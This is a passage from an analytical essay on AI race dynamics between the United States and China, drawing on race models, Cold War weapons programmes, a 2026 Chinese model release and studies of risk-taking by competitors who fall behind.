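When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from a weak winner, so it arises only if both teams are weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, it is enough for the two to be close in capability. If capability varies widely, close pairs are more common than weak pairs, which is why full knowledge is riskier in the last two rows.

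Probably no one could keep AI companies ignorant of their own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was close to the real situation, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would work. Companies now have a much better idea of what they will gain from more compute. That leaves a practical choice between the last two columns, and the model has no general result on which is better.

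### When luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extend the model by allowing the state with the worse performance to win sometimes. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level. Its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × performance lead)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 2, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20.

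In the model, if two states learn that they are far apart, the state that is behind sees that rushing probably won't help, and the leader has less reason to rush. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead.

| Capability gap | Risk of disaster at *m* = 2 | At *m* = 6 | At *m* = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 63% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 4% |

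The figures in the top row come from comparing what a state gains and loses by cutting safety. If one of two equal states cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount, and each extra win is worth its safety level times enmity. It also loses half the amount of the cut, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of 2/(*m* × enmity), which is 0.37 when *m* is 6.

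To compare openness with secrecy, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager average over all possible capability gaps. In their main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. When *m* is below 6, the race is riskier if each state knows only its own capability, because a weak state may gamble that its rival is also weak, and with some luck it wins. When *m* is above 6, the race is riskier if each state also knows its rival's capability. If luck plays no part, the risk is about 49% in both cases, compared with 20% when neither state knows either capability.

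At a decisiveness of six, which is not extreme, a state in an even race can raise its chance of winning to about 65% by dropping a tenth of its precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If they are right, telling Washington and Beijing exactly how their progress compares would help early on but could be dangerous later if they turned out to be close. A wide gap that both sides know about would remain fairly safe.

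All this assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness can cause one too, bitter rivals take fewer precautions whatever they know about each other's progress, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

### Hidden models make restraint harder

Secrecy also creates a risk when rivals are trying to slow down together. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies moving at the speed of safety research see each other's AI models only after a delay, so either could race in secret for that long. If safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, a company that races unseen for six months gets three months ahead. Its rival can then race too, but can't take back the lead.

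Pacing fails at low levels of danger however short the delay, holds at high enough levels however long the delay, and in between holds only if the delay is short enough. With one of the paper's sets of growth and discount rates and a constant level of danger, raising that level by half makes the longest workable delay about seven times as long.

Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other, so information about rivals only shows them how hard they must race to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can catch each other cheating. Openness is therefore most useful when there is an agreement to protect. Without one, it could make a close and decisive race worse.

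The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would shorten the delay between American companies, but Beijing would have to trust evaluators that it hadn't chosen.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, urging President Roosevelt to support atomic research. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Einstein and Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4% of American economic output.

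Germany had by then decided against a crash programme. In June 1942 its armaments chief, Albert Speer, and its nuclear physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) gives this as an example of a mistaken race. The United States was far ahead but thought it was level or behind.

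The mistake affected safety as well as spending. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team calculated that ignition was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

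Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right, given what they knew, to press for the Manhattan Project in 1942, but think better intelligence could have reduced the need for it. That is plausible for the start of the project but less so for the end. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but few of his colleagues followed. Correcting a false belief may not stop a race once a project has its own staff and budget and there are other uses for the weapon.

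### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records how American intelligence agencies changed their estimates of how many missiles the Soviets would have.

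| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
| --- | --- |
| December 1957 | 500 missiles by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

The Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs in 1961, all at a single site, while the United States had about 40. Khrushchev had been bluffing in the hope that Americans who thought they were far behind would give in to Soviet demands, but they built missiles faster. The United States tested its first ICBM in 1958 and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

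The agencies could watch the Soviet test range, so they knew the missile worked, but they had very little evidence about how many the Soviet Union was making. When they found no launch sites, they concluded that they might have missed them. They assumed a large and steady buildup because Soviet industry could manage one and the missiles would be valuable. In fact, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design.

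Some analysts came close to the truth much earlier. According to a US Department of Defense account, a working group reported in April 1960 that the only operational Soviet site was the test range. The official estimate stayed at 140 to 200.

The agencies also disagreed in predictable ways. In 1960 the Air Force, which was to operate most of the American missiles, expected the Soviets to have 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Army and Navy 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an intelligence memorandum. Even after the correction, the Air Force's intelligence chief insisted on about 50 in a dissent to the September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the CIA and other agencies prepared.

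Politicians had their own reasons to believe in the missile gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* concludes that John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend in the years before the 1960 election. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the excuse that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he became president.

This is good evidence that a state that believes it is behind will rush, but weaker evidence that it will cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager describe the American buildup as risky but give no example of engineers skipping safety work on the missiles. Belfield and Ruhl are more concerned with the result, which is that a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

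The Soviet Union really was behind, and it took its biggest risk after this became public. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American nuclear superiority. A year later the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba. It had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles but very few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so Gilpatric's speech was at most one cause. Still, the episode suggests that a state may not become more cautious once everyone knows it is far behind.

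In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and wrongly assumed that they would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. If American AI companies slow down but Beijing suspects that they are racing in secret, their restraint may also achieve little.

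### The reaction to Kimi K3

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the best model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to be about eight months behind the American frontier, using tests that included two sets of problems developers could not have trained on. On 16 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights it promised to publish. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the "commanding lead" was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

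The alarm quickly became an argument about regulation. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, said "This is how you lose the AI race" and criticised American rules for holding back innovation, according to ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026). The race model predicts this reaction when a leader believes its rival has caught up.

Much of the excitement came from a ranking by Arena, a company that asks people which of two models' work they prefer. Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end coding, building the parts of a website or app that users see. A week later, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), whose hacking tests had a very different result.

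| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena rating for front-end coding | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run its own code on the target | 0 | 20 |

On the scale normally used for such ratings, a 48-point lead means that people prefer Kimi K3's work about 57% of the time, which is a real advantage at one kind of task. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, Kimi K3 scored only about 39%, far behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

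The hacking tests don't measure the overall gap either. They cover one field, and the testers could run only some of their usual evaluations on Kimi K3. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, assessed the model more broadly and put it at least four months behind the American frontier, and most likely six. So China had probably narrowed the gap by a month or two since April but hadn't closed it.

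Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain part of the confusion. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on large numbers of answers from American models, and Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the weak hacking results. This would make sense, because safeguards in the public versions of American models restrict help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers would see fewer examples of it.

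The scores of a model distilled from the leader's partly reflect the leader's ability, so they are a poor guide to whether the state that is behind could overtake. Washington might see a near-tie and start to hurry even though its rival can only follow. Beijing might also overestimate its own companies and see no need for a deal. If a crackdown on distillation then slows Chinese progress, the gap will seem to widen suddenly, and Chinese leaders could see that as a loss even if their companies' independent research is no worse than before.

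The false alarm did less damage than the missile gap, partly because testers refuted it within a week. American developers didn't obviously become less careful, and their leaders began calling for a slower pace in September. Belfield and Ruhl had warned that such alarms would be common in AI. They cited the engineer Missy Cummings, who argued that a country can easily fake progress and so lead others to chase abilities that may not exist.

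Washington and Beijing can't see each other's progress equally well. Americans can download China's open models and test them however they like. Chinese researchers can use the models American companies sell, but not the stronger ones those companies keep internal, so Beijing has to guess how far ahead the Americans are. It could underestimate the gap and feel safe, or assume the worst, as the CIA did when it couldn't find Soviet missiles.

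Chip controls also make China's compute harder to estimate. Companies that train on smuggled chips have good reason to hide how much compute they have. Huawei, by contrast, showed off a new AI computing system at a Shanghai conference in July. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the display as a signal that China is amassing its own hardware. Washington therefore has to judge China's compute from trade statistics and public displays, and it may be as wrong about chips as it was about missiles.

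## Experiments and contests in which people fall behind

The race models describe how a calculating state would act. Researchers have also studied how people behave when they fall behind, in a game about an AI race and in real contests for medals and money.

### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company racing for technological supremacy. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points per round than Safe, whatever the other player did.

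A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players who won or tied the race could have a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk. Losers could not have a setback and kept their points from each round.

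The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onwards.

They had registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

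The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) It also had a larger share of South Africans, 69% compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. In the race models, a higher risk of disaster is a strong reason to hold back, but these players barely responded to it.

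### How much falling behind mattered

The claim in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis, which the researchers call exploratory. They estimated how a player's position in the race changed the odds of choosing Unsafe. A negative coefficient means that players chose Unsafe more often as their position worsened.

The coefficient is −0.296 (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounts for each player's first move, and −0.238 (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. A third version, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others in general, gives −0.286 (p = 0.064). Only the first result meets the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, and only narrowly.

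All three figures apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the other terms in the first version gives the effect after other moves.

| Previous round | Coefficient on being one step further ahead | Chance that a player one step behind chooses Unsafe, if a level player's chance is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
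| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, while players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to repeat it if they were behind. This difference between the two groups is significant (p = 0.011), but the paper gives no significance test for the totals in the last three rows. The last two rows probably cover most decisions, because players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The estimated effect of position across all situations was positive (0.106, p < 0.1), so players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

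That average may hide some fear of falling behind. Both players had the same two moves, so the only way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe more often than the rival. Reckless people therefore tended to be ahead and cautious people behind, which could hide cautious players becoming bolder as the gap grew. Giving some players a head start at random would have separated the effect of being behind from the effect of being cautious, but the researchers didn't do this. The same rule meant that winners necessarily chose Unsafe more often than losers.

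The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than position did. For a player who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move had a coefficient of 0.640 (p = 0.001), enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The coefficient dropped to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the version of the model that allows pairs to differ. A habitually reckless player may also provoke a rival into copying him, in which case the rival's Unsafe move would predict the player's next one without having caused it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these figures as causal.

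The title is therefore stronger than the results. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is a causal claim, but the evidence for it is a borderline result that reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. It is safer to say that players tended to match their rivals.

The paper's theoretical model also fits that reading better. Its four strategies are always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. None of them responds to being behind, but if players also make many random choices, the model roughly reproduces how often each group chose Unsafe.

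Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) found similar copying in a laboratory contest. The winner's choice in one round strongly affected how much risk competitors took in the next. When the researchers stopped telling players what the winner had chosen, players took significantly less risk.

If AI developers behave the same way, Chinese companies might respond more to signs that American companies are rushing than to the size of the American lead. Chinese developers could then become more careful if American companies visibly slowed down, or less careful if American companies were visibly careless, whatever happened to chip exports.

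### Why a player might choose to stay behind

The rules of the game sometimes made losing the better choice. If a rival always chooses Unsafe in a nine-round race, a player who does the same will tie, share the prize and run the maximum risk. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards will stay half a step behind, lose the race and keep the points from each round without any risk.

| Maximum risk | Expected points from matching the rival | Points from staying half a step behind |
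| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 61.2 | 16.6 |
| 60% | 27.2 | 16.6 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 16.6 |

At 90%, the player earns more than twice as much by losing.

A player who is sure to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and earns more in each round. Some of the Unsafe moves by players who were behind may therefore not have been gambles. A real developer can have an accident with its AI even while in second place, so it has a reason for caution that these players lacked.

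In the game, a player who was behind also could not gain on a rival who kept choosing Unsafe. If both chose it, both moved 1.5 steps a round and the gap stayed the same. This may be why players who were behind became a little less likely to choose Unsafe after both had done so. A risk helps the side that is behind only if the leader doesn't take it too, or if the same risk can, by luck, succeed for one side and fail for the other.

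### Weightlifters who gamble and weightlifters who give up

Weightlifting shows more clearly how risk-taking changes with position, because athletes have to announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier lift earns a better score but is more likely to fail. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has six attempts, and everyone can see the scores after each one.

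The researchers compared each athlete's announcements at different points in the same competition. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on better athletes lifting more.

| Athlete's current place | Extra weight announced, compared with being first |
| --- | --- |
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |
| Below 17th | No significant difference |

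Athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those far behind took about as much as the leader. Risk in the race models similarly peaks at a middling gap. Genakos and Pagliero suggest that athletes far behind took less risk because they had less chance of catching up. Risk also jumped between third and fourth place, where an athlete goes from holding a medal to missing one.

A second method, which accounts for the effect of earlier attempts on an athlete's rank, doubles the estimated extra weight at sixth place to 1.8 kg, half the usual increase between attempts. The athletes who took the most risk were bolder than the leader but not desperate. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by only about 1.2 percentage points, so their chance of success fell by about two points.

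The weight athletes announced depended on their distance from rivals as well as their rank. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those close to the competitor above and far ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg more, while those far behind the competitor above and close to the one below announced 1.2 kg less. Athletes far from both announced about the same as those with close rivals on both sides, but they account for only 1% of the cases.

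China is behind the United States, and no other country is close behind China. If the gap with the United States is small, China is in the position where weightlifters took the most risk. If chip controls made that gap much wider, China would be far from every other country, a position where weightlifters took less risk. This is some of the best evidence in favour of a very large lead, but the weightlifters had only their own scores to lose.

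Athletes in the lead chose lighter weights but were also more likely to fail at any given weight. An athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to succeed than the same athlete in first, which the researchers attributed to the pressure of leading.

*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* describes a natural experiment in which professional sports teams competed over two stages with unequal starting conditions. Theory predicted that the team behind would take more risks in the second stage because it had nothing to lose, but the data did not support this.

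### Fund managers who trail at mid-year

Mutual fund managers compete in a contest that restarts each January. Investors move large sums into the funds with the best results for the year, and managers usually earn a percentage of the money they manage. A manager who is behind in June may therefore gain more from a lucky second half than he would lose from an unlucky one.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility (the size of the swings in their returns) more than funds that were ahead. According to strategy+business, the effect was much stronger in the last few years of that period, as the financial press paid more attention to rankings.

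Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, showed that the effect disappears when daily returns are used instead of monthly ones. Returns on one day are correlated with returns on the next, which biases volatility estimates based only on monthly returns.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, then used daily data for 1999 to 2022 and found that both leading and trailing funds became more cautious. Compared with funds in the middle, leading funds cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points in the second half of the year, and trailing funds cut theirs by 0.34. Leaders ended up a little safer than trailers, as in the earlier study, but the trailers had not become more reckless.

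The leaders' behaviour depended on the size of their lead, which Chen and colleagues measured against the fund at the 80th percentile, the edge of the leading group. A fund that was 10% ahead of that point cut its volatility by 6.31%. Their theory predicts this when there are at least three competitors, because playing safe can't protect a small lead if one of several rivals may get lucky. The more rivals there are, the larger the lead must be for playing safe to work. This supports the claim that a big lead makes the leader careful, and also the objection that an American company with several close American rivals may not feel safe enough to slow down.

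Chen and colleagues suggest that a manager who is behind may play safe because he is afraid of losing his job. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2007) tested that explanation in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*. Managers who were behind at mid-year cut their risk relative to the leaders when they had more to fear from dismissal than to gain from higher pay, and increased it when their jobs were safe.

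This is compatible with gambling for resurrection, in which fear of losing office makes a ruler reckless, because that ruler will lose office even if he is cautious. A manager with a slightly bad year will probably keep his job if he avoids a terrible one. Chinese start-ups could be in either position, depending on how much money they have left.

### Hedge funds and outside pressure

Hedge funds face fewer restrictions on risk, and the evidence that they gamble is stronger. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024) uses confidential filings to the US financial regulator from 2013 to 2022. The worst and best fifths of funds at mid-year both increased their volatility relative to their peers, but the funds that were behind accounted for most of the effect.

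The effect is modest. A fund at the bottom of the ranking had a second-half volatility 0.2 percentage points higher than one at the top, when the average fund's monthly volatility was 4%. The median fund held $1.1 billion, so professionals with a great deal at stake take more risk when they are behind, but usually only a little more.

Funds increased their risk more after poor results if their investors could withdraw money quickly or if they depended on a few large investors. Funds that had borrowed money increased their risk less, which fits the idea that lenders restrain them. Similarly, impatient investors could push a Chinese AI company that is behind to take more risk, while a strict regulator could restrain it.

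### From players to states

The most obvious weakness of the AI race experiment is that the prize was £2. Such small stakes may make people careless or lead them to play for fun. The weightlifters and fund managers had much more to win and lose, and their behaviour depended on how far behind they were and what would happen to them if they failed. Their results deserve more weight as evidence of how position affects risk-taking. The AI race experiment is more useful for understanding how rivals react to each other's safety choices, because the other contests had no such choices.

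These contestants risked mainly their own score, earnings or job, or their investors' money. When states share the risk, each benefits less from its own caution, but it also can't escape the damage by coming second, as the players in the experiment could. The studies don't show which effect matters more, because none of them included a disaster that hurt everyone.

Weightlifters and online game players also decide quickly and mostly on their own. A government has more time to think, and its advisers and rival ministries could stop a rash decision, or push it through if the security services were in charge. The contests are a better guide to corner-cutting by companies, where a few executives choose when to release a model and can see how their rivals are doing.

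Chip controls would also put China behind in a different way from the players in the experiment, who fell behind by choosing Safe more often than their rivals and could move faster whenever they liked. A developer short of chips can't match the leader's speed just by skipping safety tests.

The players who were behind could not steal or damage their rival's work, so the experiment can't show whether a state would turn to theft or sabotage instead. The study of professional teams tested the prediction that leaders would use sabotage to protect their position, and the evidence did not support that either.

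## Safety in Soviet programmes to catch up with the West

For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was in the position that critics of chip controls fear China will end up in. The country was behind the United States in important weapons, it had the scientists to catch up, and its leaders thought that staying behind could be fatal. It is the best-documented case of a state in that position, because many of its secrets came out after 1989 and doctors have followed the people it harmed for decades.

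### Plutonium from Mayak

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and Stalin wanted to end that monopoly as quickly as possible. Work began in May 1946 on Mayak, a plutonium plant in the southern Urals. Its first reactor started in June 1948, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). The plant had made weapons-grade plutonium by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

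Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and chemists then dissolve the fuel to extract it. Fuel just out of the reactor contains a lot of radioactive iodine, most of which decays if operators leave the fuel to cool for about 90 days. Operators at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, processed fuel early for many years, according to *Plutopia*, the Wilson Center's account of a talk by the historian Kate Brown. Waiting would mainly have delayed the supply of plutonium once, by up to three months.

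The managers also had to dispose of radioactive liquid. They put the most dangerous waste in tanks and poured much of the rest into the Techa, a river that villagers downstream drank from. Between 1949 and 1956 they discharged more than 100 petabecquerels of radioactivity, about 98% of it in the two years to November 1951. About 28,000 people lived along the river. Officials began restricting use of the water in 1951 and moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961, after the villagers had received most of their dose. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts. Most people receive two or three millisieverts a year from natural sources.

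Workers at the first reactor received an average of 936 mSv in 1949, according to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority (2008), and more than 30% received over 1,000 mSv a year in 1950 and 1951. By 1957 doses had fallen to 50 mSv a year. Haste only partly explains the high early doses. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a statistical study of these workers, attributes them to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. But the plant had adopted safety standards in 1948, so its managers knew something about the dangers.

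In September 1957 a tank of the most dangerous waste exploded and released 740 PBq. About 90% fell close to the plant. The rest contaminated a strip some 300 km long where 270,000 people lived, and the authorities evacuated about 10,200 of them. A common rule of thumb is that one person dies of cancer for every 20 sieverts spread across a population. Applying it to the total doses that Standring and colleagues report gives an estimate of roughly 290 deaths.

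*Stochastic parametric skeletal dosimetry model for humans*, a study of radiation doses to bone marrow, reports that leukaemia among about 30,000 Techa residents rose with the dose they received. It also reports an increase after the 1957 explosion that was not statistically significant.

### A missile for the anniversary

Nikita Khrushchev, whose boasts had helped create the imaginary missile gap, needed real missiles by 1960. The first Soviet long-range missile, the R-7, had proved a poor weapon, and Mikhail Yangel was designing a better one, the R-16. Yangel and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, hoped to launch it successfully by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*.

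Crews fuelled the rocket on 23 October with liquids that ignite when they meet. The rocket leaked, and then an electrical fault burst the wrong set of seals, which let propellant into the pipes leading to the first-stage engines. After that the rocket could stay fuelled for two days at most. The crews had no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellant would have left it unusable for a later launch. The head of the test range later said that his team had proposed draining it anyway, but that their superiors refused. Engineers therefore repaired the rocket while it was fully fuelled and ran several tests at once to save time.

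Under the safety rules, everyone who wasn't essential should have left the pad, but about 250 people were there on the evening of 24 October. Nedelin sat within 20 metres of the rocket. He had taken at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when it would fly. Half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switching device that the crew had left in the wrong position after a test. The rocket's batteries were already on, so the second-stage engine fired into the fuel tank below it.

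The official death toll is 92, but other estimates go as high as 165. The dead included Nedelin, two of Yangel's deputies and the chief designer of the control system. Draining the rocket would have meant losing the missile and probably missing the anniversary, but keeping it fuelled destroyed the missile anyway, wrecked the pad and killed people the programme badly needed.

Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the government hid the explosion until 1989. The government's inquiry blamed overconfidence and a design flaw, punished nobody and recommended that the tests resume in November.

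### The submarine K-19

The United States also had a large lead at sea. It deployed its Polaris missile submarines in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent until 1970, according to the Cryptologic Almanac's *The Widowmaker*, a history from the US National Security Agency. Meanwhile, the Soviet navy built K-19, its first nuclear-powered submarine with ballistic missiles, which shipbuilders launched less than six months after starting construction.

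*Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) uses Russian and Western reports to reconstruct the accident that followed. The reports disagree about whether the submarine had an emergency cooling system. Some say that the builders left it out because fitting it would have delayed the submarine, while another says that they fitted one and it failed. During an early test, the pressure in one reactor's cooling system rose to about twice the design limit because the gauges weren't working. The captain in charge did not report this, so nobody made the necessary repairs.

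On 4 July 1961 a pipe cracked aboard the submarine K-19 during an exercise in the North Atlantic. The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat and reached 800°C. Crewmen in raincoats and gas masks improvised a cooling system from the drinking-water supply, welding in teams of three for five to ten minutes at a time. The repair worked, but eight of the 139 people aboard died of radiation, seven of them within ten days. Some Western sources give a toll of up to 30.

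Almost no radioactivity escaped from the submarine. But Mikhail Gorbachev later argued that the United States could have mistaken an explosion for an attack and started a third world war, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006). He was praising the crew, so he had reason to stress the danger. Still, an accident that mainly threatens one side can become a disaster for both if a rival mistakes it for an attack.

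### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme grew out of Moscow's mistaken belief that the Americans were still running theirs. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced the outbreak to the laboratory by working out where 66 of the patients had probably been that week. Sixty of them were in a narrow zone about 4 km long that began at the laboratory, and livestock died along the same line up to 50 km away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and very rarely for the rest of the month. According to the National Security Archive, Meselson had earlier doubted that a laboratory accident was to blame, so the finding went against his earlier view.

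At least 66 people died. The laboratory may have released less than a gram of spores, possibly only a few milligrams.

Nobody has documented a deadline in this case, and Meselson and colleagues left the cause of the leak open. Infection Control Today attributes it to a faulty filter, which could happen in a programme under no pressure. The secrecy did more obvious damage. According to the newspaper Dawn, the military did not notify the civilian authorities. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release, when at least 14 people had already died. Many victims fell ill more than a week after breathing in the spores, so with a prompt warning doctors could have given some of them antibiotics in time.

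### Risks the United States took while ahead

The United States may not have been more careful than the Soviet Union while it was ahead, which would weaken the case that being behind caused the Soviet accidents. In 1948, when no other country had an atomic bomb, Herbert Parker, the health physicist at the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, stopped production because radioactive iodine and particles were coming out of the chimneys. Brown writes in *Plutopia* that two days later a team from the Atomic Energy Commission reprimanded him and ordered the plant back to full speed.

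In 1949 Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had not cooled long enough, in an experiment called the Green Run. Its scientists wanted to see whether they could trace the radioactive material as it spread across eastern Washington, and they didn't warn the people who lived there. Hanford had also shortened the cooling time in 1944, under wartime pressure, when Americans still feared a German bomb.

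On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had misjudged how part of its fuel would react. The organisers had not evacuated the inhabited islands to the east, and they went ahead although the winds had become less favourable. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The American lead had narrowed by then, since the Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear device seven months earlier.

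The two countries' safety records still differed. Mayak's workers received substantially higher doses than Hanford's. Ølgaard found credible reports of 35 accidents and incidents on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships and five on American ones, and he knew of no Western ship whose reactor had lost its coolant. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, but far fewer than seven times as many. Ølgaard warns that some Western accidents may be missing, because more information was available about the Soviet ones.

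The United States had fatal accidents at sea too. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with all 129 people aboard, probably after a seawater pipe failed. The US Navy then introduced a safety programme for its submarines.

### Whether the Soviet Union became more careful as it caught up

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had at least as many long-range missiles as the United States. If the gap had caused Soviet carelessness, safety should have improved around then.

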